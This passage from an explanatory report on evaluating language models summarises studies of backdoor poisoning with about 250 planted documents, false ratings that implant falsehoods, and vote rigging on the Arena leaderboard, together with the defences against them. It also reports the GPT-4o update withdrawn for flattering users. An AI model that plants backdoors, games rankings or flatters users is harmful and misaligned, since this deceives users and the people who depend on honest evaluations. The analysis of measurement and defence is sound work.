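The Wikipedia result is more relevant to usage data because it shows that an attacker who can predict when someone will collect data needs to be active only around that time. A developer that always samples conversations from the two weeks before a planned launch gives attackers a similar opportunity. But unlike a Wikipedia editor, who can choose the article that will enter the snapshot, a chatbot user can't choose which conversations the developer will draw.

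*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) considers an attacker whose position is closer to the chatbot user's, one who can only post on the web like anyone else and doesn't know which pages a developer will collect. When a sample is drawn at random from a pool, not knowing what will be picked doesn't reduce the attacker's expected share. If 1% of the pool comes from the attacker, then on average 1% of the sample will too.

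### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much planted text it takes to corrupt a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data, designed to make the model write gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

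With 250 planted documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It didn't work with 100. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. When Souly and colleagues further trained existing models, they again found that the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

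This is good evidence that a determined outsider could plant enough text to create a simple backdoor, though Anthropic, in its own summary, describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviours as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted this way would survive the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. When they continued training some of their models on clean text, the backdoors gradually weakened.

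The figure of 250 doesn't apply to a test set drawn from usage. A model can learn a rare association because most of its other training data are unrelated to the trigger phrase and don't contradict the association. In an average, each ordinary item counts as much as a planted one, so the effect of 250 planted turns depends on the size of the pool. They could add 25 failures per 100,000 turns in a pool of one million, but only 0.25 in a pool of 100 million. An attack on an average therefore becomes harder as the pool grows, whereas Souly and colleagues conclude that training attacks become easier as datasets grow.

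The study does show a weakness of tests drawn from ordinary use. Real users are unlikely to type an attacker's secret phrase, so a random sample of their conversations would probably not trigger the backdoor, and a corrupted model could pass the test even if nobody had tampered with those conversations.

### Votes from ordinary users

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied a data source much closer to usage-drawn tests. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can only write prompts and rate replies. The attacker gets the model to state a falsehood some of the time and rates those replies positively. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model may learn to repeat the falsehood to other users.

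The researchers simulated this with two open models of about 7 billion parameters and reported their main results for one of them, Zephyr-7B-beta. They trained it on 2,000 ratings, a tenth of which came from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about an imaginary animal, the model's rate of choosing the false claim rose from 5% to as much as 65%. In an experiment on false financial news, 100 planted ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed.

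The effect was much less consistent when the model had to write its own answers. It produced insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks, but with up to 5,000 ratings it went back to its original knowledge when asked about the invented facts. Even when half of 10,000 ratings came from the attacker, the false claim appeared in only 16% of open answers. With a different training method, the model gave the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues call this comparable to their main result, but the figures seem to show a weaker effect.

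The study shows that false ratings can change a small model if the developer trains on them without effective checks. It doesn't show that this would work on ChatGPT, because the researchers did not attack a commercial system, and companies may filter ratings in ways that outsiders can't see.

An attacker has the same access to a test set, because a pool drawn from usage contains prompts and ratings from ordinary accounts. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to testing, as a comparison of the three studies shows. The last column of the table applies the limit derived earlier to a test average in which planted items have the same share.

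| Study | Planted share | Effect on the trained model | Most the same share could move a test average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 0.00025% of images | Misclassified a chosen image in 60% of attempts | 0.25 per 100,000 |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.00016% of text (largest models) | Wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase | 0.16 per 100,000 |
| Hillel and colleagues | About 1% of ratings | Chose false news 73% of the time, up from 34% | 1 percentage point |

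A change of one percentage point in users' approval could still matter if two versions of a model are nearly tied. The risk is greater when a developer uses ratings for both training and testing. False ratings could teach the model a bad habit, and more ratings from the same accounts could then make the habit look like an improvement. OpenAI's GPT-4o update went wrong in a similar way without an attacker. On public comparison sites, votes decide the whole ranking, so people who want to change the ranking have an obvious reason to cast false votes.

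## Gaming leaderboards built on user votes

The best-known site that ranks AI models by users' votes opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the de facto standard for comparing models. The paper also notes that a developer often ends up with several versions of a new model, and that a clear lead on such a site can influence which one the developer releases.

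A model's rank can mislead because someone cast false votes, because the developer tried many versions and published only the best, or because the developer trained the model on the site's prompts. Only the false votes are poisoning, since every vote can be honest in the other two cases.

### From votes to a ranking

Arena names the two models in a comparison only after the visitor has voted. If Arena simply counted wins, a model that happened to meet weak opponents would rank too high. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each model $i$ a strength $\pi_i$, and the probability that model $i$ beats model $j$ is

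$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

Ratings put these strengths on a more convenient scale. If $r_i$ is model $i$'s rating, the same probability is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

Suppose models A, B and C have ratings of 1,300, 1,200 and 1,100. A should win 64% of its votes against B, and B should win 64% against C. A is rated 200 points above C, so it should win 76% of its votes against C, even if no visitor has compared them.

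Arena chooses the ratings that make the users' votes most probable. It calculates all the ratings together, so a vote between models B and C can also change model A's position.

The rating method assumes that conditions stay the same, but visitors' prompts change. Singh and colleagues report that Russian prompts rose from 1% of all prompts in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that the site no longer shows to visitors keeps a rating based on older prompts. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models and a changing mix of tasks, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. Arena has since promised to mark retired models and now keeps a public list of them.

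### False votes

An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognise its anonymous replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) found this fairly easy. Asking "Who are you?" usually made a model name itself or its maker, but Arena discards votes when a reply reveals the model's identity. The researchers therefore collected replies from 22 models and trained simple software to recognise each model by the words it used. With the best prompts, the software correctly judged whether a reply came from the chosen model more than 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

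Huang and colleagues then simulated attacks on a copy of the leaderboard, using about 1.7 million real past votes. The simulated attacker voted for or against the chosen model whenever that model seemed to appear, and otherwise didn't vote.

| Model | Change in rank | False votes | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
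| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker spends most of the time waiting for the target model to appear. With about 130 models on the leaderboard, each one appears in roughly one pair in 65, so the attacker sends about 65 prompts for every vote.

The 3,127 votes that took Claude 3.5 Sonnet to first place would make up about 6% of all the votes on that model. They could change its share of wins by at most about six percentage points, by the limit derived in the previous section. That is enough to change its rank because models near each other on the leaderboard often have very similar ratings.

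*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to rig votes without waiting for the favoured model to appear. Since Arena calculates all ratings together, the attacker votes on every pair and chooses whichever vote most helps the favoured model. For example, a vote against the model ranked one place above it helps, whichever model that one is paired with.

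In a simulation where the attacker could identify every model, 20,000 votes of this kind raised the favoured model by about 10 places on average. The simpler strategy of voting only when that model appeared raised it by about four. The new strategy still raised the favoured model by five or six places when it appeared in none of the pairs. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

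Attackers would do worse in more realistic conditions. When Min and colleagues used software to identify the models on a smaller leaderboard of 25, the favoured models rose three to five places on average, depending on how much the attacker knew about past votes. Those models started well below the top. Huang and colleagues found that low-ranked models needed only about 30% as many false votes as high-ranked ones to move up a few places, so these results are weak evidence of how easily someone could capture first place.

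#### Countermeasures

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences, nearly all of it for building the recognition software. Arena could make an attack far more expensive by ignoring votes on prompts that someone has used before. The attacker would then have to train new software for each prompt, at a cost of about $2.20. The 206,000 prompts needed to move Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first would cost about $450,000.

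The rule would do less to stop a developer from promoting its own model. The developer could recognize the model's replies on Arena by adding a watermark (a hidden pattern of words) to them or by checking Arena's replies against its own logs.

Another defence is to look for people who vote strangely. Huang and colleagues compared each user's votes with normal preferences, which caught attackers who voted at random when their favoured model was absent. The method failed against attackers who copied the public ranking in those votes. Publishing slightly inaccurate ratings made the copying easier to detect but also made the leaderboard less accurate.

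Min and colleagues got similarly mixed results. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed about 80% of the gain from a simple attack. A test for unusual voting caught one of their more advanced attacks at first, but when the attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, the detection rate fell to 20%, and doing so reduced the gain by less than 15%.

They also tried discarding votes for the weaker model when the ratings gave the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning, but the attacker still gained six or seven places. The filter discards honest votes too, because users sometimes prefer the weaker model's reply. If the stronger model should win 75% of the time, the filter removes the 25% of honest votes that favor the weaker one, so the stronger model appears to win every time.

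#### Has anyone done it?

Both teams told Arena about the problem in 2024, and neither cast false votes on the live site. Min and colleagues checked that their software could recognise replies from the real site, and it identified between 22 and 30 out of every 30 replies from three models. But neither team tested a complete attack against Arena's actual defences.

Those defences already included protection against bots, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users. While working with Huang and colleagues, Arena was adding logins and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began removing votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns in September 2025. In January 2026 it became more consistent about applying its filter for replies that reveal a model's identity.

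In a note included in Huang and colleagues' paper, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. More recently, Pertsch (2026) said in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena* that the maintainers of RoboArena, another site, which compares software for controlling robots, had seen some evidence of manipulation and taken steps to protect the results. The manipulation may not have involved false votes, so this isn't evidence that the attacks simulated on Arena have happened in practice.

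### Publishing the best of many versions

Developers can also test an unreleased model on Arena under a codename and receive its score privately. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March. A developer could publish the version with the highest score and keep the others secret.

This inflates the score even if all 27 versions are identical and every voter is honest. Each version meets different opponents, prompts and voters, so some score above their true rating by luck and others below it. The highest score probably belongs to one of the lucky ones. If $\hat\beta_k$ is the estimated rating of version $k$, and all $N$ versions have the same true rating $\beta$, then

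$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > \beta$$

The size of the effect depends on how many versions there are and how many votes each receives. Against evenly matched opponents with settled ratings, a rating based on $n$ votes has a standard error of about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points. The next table uses this formula to show how far, on average, the best score would exceed the true rating if all the versions were identical.

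| Identical versions tested | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the difference was within the expected margin of error. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that can publish the higher score and hide the lower one benefits from such random error.

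The two sides also disagreed about how much a developer could gain. In simulations by Singh and colleagues, the gain was about 100 points with 10 versions and about 50 points with 20. Arena objected that the 100-point figure depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The larger figures are plausible only if the versions really differ in how much voters like them.

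In practice, the versions entered usually differ. Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better than the other on different tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, and nine other models ranked between them. Chance could also explain part of this gap, but some of it may reflect a real preference among voters.

Arena argues that it is good to help developers find the version people like best. In its reply to the study, it also said that the effect of luck disappears as new votes come in. If a model's first 1,000 votes put it 22 points too high, another 9,000 votes would reduce the error to about 2 points. But the inflated score appears at launch, when it probably gets the most attention. New votes also can't correct for a version that voters consistently prefer but that is no better at anything else.

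Singh and colleagues also said that private testing was unfair because only a few favoured companies knew about it. Arena answered that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could take part if there was capacity. However, it promised to state explicitly that all developers could test several versions, which suggests that the earlier rules were not clear enough. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competitor of the companies they criticised. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025.

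#### The rules in 2026

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions, and to set a strict limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. Arena did neither. Under its October 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, it still lets developers test several unreleased versions, limited only by its system's constraints, and shares the results privately.

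Arena did change how it presents the scores. Since September 2025, it has labeled models that were tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until they collect enough new votes. This addresses the problem of luck, although readers may ignore the label, and the required number of votes isn't in the policy. In its first response to the study, Arena had proposed 2,000 new votes, but only for developers that tested more than 10 models at once.

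### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard, which puzzled some users who didn't find it better than models ranked below it. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a likely reason was that Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one available to users.

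In a response quoted by Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the votes, with the replies, so that people could judge for themselves, and added the public version of Maverick to the site.

The rating was misleading because it applied to the experimental model and not to the one people could download. Voters may really have preferred the experimental model's replies, so luck isn't needed to explain the result. More votes on the experimental version would have made its rating more accurate, but they would not have measured the downloadable model.

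It is also unclear how the episode relates to Meta's 27 private versions. Singh and colleagues couldn't see those versions' scores, so they couldn't show that Meta chose the experimental Maverick because it had done best, or calculate how many points Meta gained from the choice.

Arena later closed much of this loophole. Its rules already required a listed model to be publicly available. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that by April 2026, Arena let developers list a model up to two weeks before its release but required them to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release. If Arena finds a difference, it removes the model until it can retest it. The rule relies partly on developers' honesty, because Arena may not be able to tell whether two versions are the same.

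### Training on Arena's prompts

When Arena sends a visitor's prompt to a developer's model, the developer can keep the prompt and use it for training. Developers that test more models, or whose models appear more often, therefore collect more data.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's models received 20.4% of the data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with publicly available weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of the comparisons. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a smaller company, was 3.3%.

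Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also objected that the study put the share of open models at about 9%, when the real figure was 40.9%. Most of this gap comes from the definition of "open". The 9% covered only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for other models with public weights gives 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

To test how much the data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' respective training examples. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, and the total amount of training was the same for each copy. The researchers compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

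| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the training improved performance on Arena without making the model better in general. But MMLU doesn't test conversational skill, so the Arena data might have made the model better at chatting with anyone, which would be a real improvement.

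Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge instead of Arena's own visitors. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with rankings on the live site. That correlation is a good reason to expect some benefit on the live site, but it doesn't show how much. Raising a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% is a gain of about 200 points on the Bradley-Terry scale, but a model trained to match GPT-4o's preferences might gain much less with human voters.

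Repeated prompts are another reason to expect a benefit. In a sample of about 197,000 one-turn conversations, Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. Including prompts with nearly the same meaning raised this to 9%. A developer with one month's prompts therefore already has some of the next month's test. As with the recurring requests discussed earlier, the score of a model trained on these prompts would fairly reflect how well it serves Arena's visitors but overstate its ability elsewhere.

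Arena's visitors aren't typical of all users. Singh and colleagues say many of them are software developers, and cite an analysis of 33,000 Arena prompts that found dozens about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. If a company's customers use its model for legal work or long documents, adapting the model to Arena could make it worse for them.

Arena hasn't tried to stop developers from training on its data. An earlier version of its rules, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, offered developers of unreleased models a sample of up to 20% of the votes. The October 2026 policy still provides for sharing conversations with these developers, with the stated aim of helping them improve their models. A high rank may therefore partly reflect access to the site's data, and readers of the leaderboard can't see how much data each developer received or used.

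### When honest feedback misleads

Arena has also had problems with measures that reward the wrong behaviour. In June 2026 it launched Agent Arena, which ranks models on longer tasks using signals such as how often users object or have to repeat a request. One of its measures recorded whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. A model could earn credit on this measure only after making a mistake, so models that made more mistakes had more chances to do well. Arena changed the measure in September 2026.

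OpenAI had a more serious failure of this kind with a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy (flattering its users). It had relied on user ratings in both training and testing. People rate a reply when they read it, and they can honestly like one that is bad for them. Someone furious with a relative may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that takes their side, and only later regret acting on its advice.

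Testing the update on more people wouldn't have solved the problem. If users approve of 70% of the old model's replies and 72% of the new model's, with a million ratings for each, the standard error of the difference is only about 0.06 percentage points. The developer can then be almost certain that approval has risen, but still doesn't know whether the new replies are more helpful or just more flattering.

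The defences against leaderboard manipulation would not have helped either. The ratings came from real users, so a filter for suspicious accounts would have had nothing to remove. OpenAI tested the same update that it released, so Arena's rule against switching models would not have applied. New ratings would probably have favoured the update too, if people kept enjoying the flattery.

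## What stratified sampling does to an estimate

A simple random sample has roughly the same mix of conversations as its pool. If 10% of the conversations in a pool are about medicine, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 of them, but could easily contain 85 or 115. If the model does badly on medical questions, that difference alone changes its score.

In stratified sampling, the developer divides the pool into non-overlapping groups (strata), draws a random sample from each, and weights each group's result by its share of the pool. This prevents the estimate from being skewed by drawing too many or too few items from a group by chance.

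### The estimate and its error

Suppose the pool has $N$ items, of which $N_h$ belong to stratum $h$. That stratum's weight is its share of the pool, $W_h = N_h/N$. If $\bar{y}_h$ is the failure rate in the sample from stratum $h$, the estimate for the whole pool is

$$\hat{\mu} = \sum_h W_h\,\bar{y}_h$$

The variance of this estimate depends on the number of items drawn from each stratum, $n_h$, and on how much the results vary within it. If $S_h$ is the standard deviation within stratum $h$, then

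$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

The standard error is the square root of this. The formula assumes independent items and a sample much smaller than the pool. For a failure rate $p_h$, $S_h$ is $\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$.

Differences between strata don't appear in the formula, because the developer knows the size of each stratum and no longer leaves the sample's mix of strata to chance. Stratifying therefore helps most when the strata differ a lot from each other and the items within each stratum are alike.

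### How many items to take from each stratum

There are three common ways to divide a sample between strata. Proportional allocation gives each stratum the same share of the sample as it has of the pool, and equal allocation takes the same number of items from each. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, takes more items from strata that are large or have varied results. *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains that the number of items taken from each stratum is proportional to $N_h S_h$, the stratum's size times the standard deviation of its results, and that this gives the estimate the smallest possible variance for a given sample size.

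Suppose 90% of a pool is ordinary requests, on which the model fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% is risky requests, on which it fails 10% of the time. The overall failure rate is 1.09%. The table shows the standard error from testing 1,000 items.

| Method | Ordinary items | Risky items | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 900 | about 100 | 0.33 |
| Proportional allocation | 900 | 100 | 0.31 |
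| Equal allocation | 500 | 500 | 0.18 |
| Neyman allocation | 487 | 513 | 0.18 |

Proportional allocation hardly reduces the error here. Although the two failure rates are far apart, only 8% of the total variance comes from the difference between strata. The rest comes from uncertainty about which individual requests will fail. Neyman allocation reduces the error much more, and a simple random sample would need about 3,200 items to match it.

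Equal allocation does almost as well in this example, but only by coincidence. If both strata had the same failure rate, its standard error would be 28% larger than that of a simple random sample, because half the test would come from a tenth of the traffic.

The benefit can be much larger when the strata do differ. In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest*, Wang, Whitworth and colleagues (2025) measured how well search results matched queries, which they stratified by topic and popularity. With 2,000 queries, stratifying reduced the standard deviation used in their error calculations from 0.184 to 0.096. Using a language model for most of the labelling also let Pinterest increase its samples to 5,000 queries. Together, these changes reduced the smallest difference that an experiment could reliably detect from 1.3–1.5% to 0.25% or less.

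### Allocation and weights are different choices

Allocation is how many items the developer tests from each stratum, and a stratum's weight is how much it counts in the final score. People easily confuse the two because in a simple random sample both follow the stratum's share of the pool.

With Neyman allocation, the developer in the example would see about 52 failures in 1,000 items. A reported failure rate of 5.2% would overstate the true rate almost fivefold, because risky requests make up half the sample but only a tenth of the pool. The correct calculation multiplies the failure rate for ordinary requests by 0.9 and the rate for risky requests by 0.1, then adds the results. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that the weights should follow the size of each group even when the sample doesn't.

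A developer could also weight both strata at 0.5. The score would then be 5.05%, however the developer allocated the sample. This is a legitimate average across categories, but it doesn't measure how often users will see a failure. A claim that a test "samples evenly across categories" is therefore ambiguous unless the developer publishes the weights.

### Reweighting after the sample is drawn

A developer that has already drawn a simple random sample can still sort it into strata and weight each stratum by its share of the pool. If 120 of the 1,000 items are risky instead of the expected 100, the unadjusted failure rate will be about 1.29% on average. Reweighting brings the average back to 1.09%.

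Reweighting works nearly as well as proportional allocation. In the example, the standard error is about 0.32 percentage points. But reweighting can't match the precision of Neyman allocation, because the sample still contains only about 100 risky items. It also can't help when a stratum has no items in the sample.

Reweighting is useful when the mix of traffic is about to change. If the developer expects risky requests to grow from 10% to 20% of traffic, it can change the weights without running the model again, and the forecast rises to 2.08%. This assumes the model keeps failing at the same rate within each stratum.

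### Choosing an allocation before knowing the results

To use Neyman's rule, the developer needs to know how much the results vary within each stratum, but it runs the test partly to find that out.

One solution is a small pilot. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes checking 10 items from every stratum and using the results to allocate the remaining checks. If $X$ of $m$ pilot items are correct, the method estimates the accuracy as

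$$\frac{X+\tfrac{1}{2}}{m+1}$$

Without the extra half, a stratum with no failures in the pilot would appear to have no variation, and the developer might sample too few items from it.

Ten items are too few to estimate a rare failure rate well, however. Suppose the pilot in the example finds no failures among the ordinary items and one among the risky ones. The formula then estimates the ordinary failure rate at 4.5% instead of 0.1%. The developer would test about 838 ordinary and 162 risky items, with a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. That is lower than the error from a simple random sample but well above the 0.18 points possible if the developer knew the true failure rates.

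Another solution is to use a smaller, cheaper model to guide the sampling. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had such a model answer each question ten times and grouped the questions by how much its answers disagreed. They then used its consistency to decide how many questions from each group to give the larger model. With 70 labelled questions, this reduced the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with a uniform sample. They tested the method only on questions with known answers, so it may work less well for judging harmful replies.

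The developer can also understate the standard error. With Neyman allocation, there is about a 61% chance that the 487 ordinary items in the example contain no failures. The usual formula would then take the ordinary stratum's failure rate to be zero and give a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points instead of 0.18.

### Oversampling rare failures

Rare failures are the strongest reason to sample some strata more heavily and then correct for the uneven sampling. Williams and colleagues propose doing this in future replays.

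A uniform sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million. But suppose a filter can pick out 1% of the traffic that contains 90% of these failures. A million conversations from that 1% would contain about nine. Multiplying their failure rate by the stratum's weight, 0.01, estimates how often the failures caught by the filter occur in the whole pool. The developer would also have to sample the other 99% of traffic, because the filter misses a tenth of the failures.

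Importance sampling extends this idea from whole strata to individual items. If an item has probability $P$ of appearing in ordinary use and the developer samples it with probability $Q$, the developer weights its result by $P/Q$. An item that is ten times as likely to appear in the test as in real use gets a weight of one tenth.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tried this on school mathematics problems with variable names and numbers. They calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that would take about ten million uniformly sampled questions. Failures were highly concentrated. In one set of problems, 82% of a model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. The researchers learned which values caused failures and sampled them more often, so they needed up to 156 times fewer runs for the same precision. A developer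 would probably find failures harder to locate in real conversations, because those don't come from a template with a known list of values.

Harmful replies can also be rare because the model usually answers a given request safely but occasionally doesn't. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. The researchers also estimated the probability of a harmful reply by altering the model's internal activity to make such replies more likely, then correcting for the change. This matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A test that takes one reply per conversation would show few of these failures for any one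 request, but it can still estimate how common they are across a large sample.

These corrections can make an estimate very inaccurate if the developer misjudges where failures occur. In the Neyman example, one failure on an ordinary item adds 0.18 percentage points to the estimate, while one on a risky item adds 0.02. If the developer had tested 50 ordinary items, one failure among them would add 1.8 points. Liu, Liu and colleagues found that methods which corrected each item separately did worse than uniform sampling, because the smaller model often mispredicted which questions would be difficult for the larger one. Kim, Gu and colleagues limit the problem by always including some uniformly sampled items.

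The correction also works only when the distribution of requests is known. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, generate artificial prompts from random numbers and gradually search for those that produce extremely long or repetitive replies. They can estimate how likely such a reply is for these prompts with as few as 200 tests, but they warn that their results do not estimate how often users would see the behaviour.

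Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate instead of oversampling. They measure how likely each test request is to produce a bad reply, then use the ten highest probabilities to predict the worst case in a much larger set. The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That accuracy may be enough to warn a developer about a danger, but a tenfold error is too large for a gate with a precise limit.

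### Stratified human review

Developers can use the same methods to check an automatic grader. A language model can grade every reply cheaply, but people have to check some of the grades, and their time is expensive.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) calculates how many human ratings are needed when the automatic grader is more reliable on some replies than on others. In one example, 1,000 replies fall into two equal groups. The grader's marks explain 80% of the variation in human ratings in the first group and 30% in the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings without a grader, people need to rate at least 94 replies, with 33 from the first group and 61 from the second.

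Kim contrasts this with a design that needs 195 ratings, but that design assigns most of them to the group where the grader is already reliable. By the same formula, rating an equal share of both groups would take about 101, so the best allocation saves only 7%. In other examples, Kim finds savings of up to 12.9%, but just over 2% when the grader's reliability differs only moderately between groups. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) also applies Neyman's rule to human ratings, in randomised experiments where a machine has already scored the material.

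Stratifying can also help correct the grader's mistakes. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, group replies by how confident the grader is, estimate its error rates separately for each group, and then combine the groups by weight. Compared with the best alternative, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, which makes the typical error up to about 16% smaller. They accept some bias in exchange for less random variation.

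Simple stratified designs are hard to improve on. Liu, Zou and colleagues compared several methods on datasets in which people had already rated every item, so they could check each estimate against the full result. They first sorted replies into ten groups by automatic score and sampled each group in proportion to its size. Using the scores again to correct the final estimate reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5% in their main tests.

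Unequal allocation sometimes helped more, but it could also increase the error. Error increased when the grader was confident about a group of replies whose human ratings varied a lot, because people then checked too few of them. One method that used a pilot to adjust the allocation improved the estimates for 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in tests of human preferences it helped in only one of eight cases. Its 95% confidence intervals for the question-answering systems contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. More accurate scores for individual systems didn't always make it easier to pick the best one, which matters to a developer choosing between versions of a model.

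### Who decides which category an item belongs to

To stratify a pool, the developer needs a category for every item before it runs the new model. These categories are often "declared", which can mean either that the evaluator fixed a list of categories and sorted the items itself, or that the sender of the traffic stated the category.

Pinterest's software assigns each query to an interest from the company's own list, such as beauty or art. The company also divides queries into four levels of popularity, the lowest of which contains queries searched fewer than ten times. People don't choose either category when they search, although what they type affects both.

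ChatGPT users categorize their own conversations when they turn on Temporary Chat or decide whether OpenAI may use them to improve its models. Williams and colleagues use these settings to decide which conversations enter the pool, not to divide it into strata. Excluding a category affects the score in the same way as giving it a weight of zero. A customer's choice of product, such as Codex for programming, can also reveal something about their use.

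OpenAI's list of 20 kinds of misbehaviour is also fixed, but it can't supply strata for sampling because it describes the new model's replies. Nobody knows whether a reply will contain harassment, for example, until the model has written it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate for the whole pool is unbiased however the pool is divided into strata, provided the sample includes at least one item from every stratum. The estimate is therefore still right on average if software puts a third of medical questions in the wrong stratum. It will probably be less precise, though, and the figure for "medicine" will no longer describe medical questions accurately.

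The weights and the sample have to use the same labels. Suppose customers describe 10% of their traffic as risky, but the developer's software classifies 15% of it that way. If the model fails on 10% of the requests the software calls risky and 0.1% of the others, the true failure rate is about 1.6%. A developer that took the weights from the customers and the failure rates from the software would report 1.09%.

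### The guarantee applies to the pool

The guarantees of stratified sampling concern random error. If the weights are correct and the allocation is fixed in advance, the estimate is right on average for the pool the developer samples from, and the standard error indicates how far a single estimate is likely to be from that pool's true rate.

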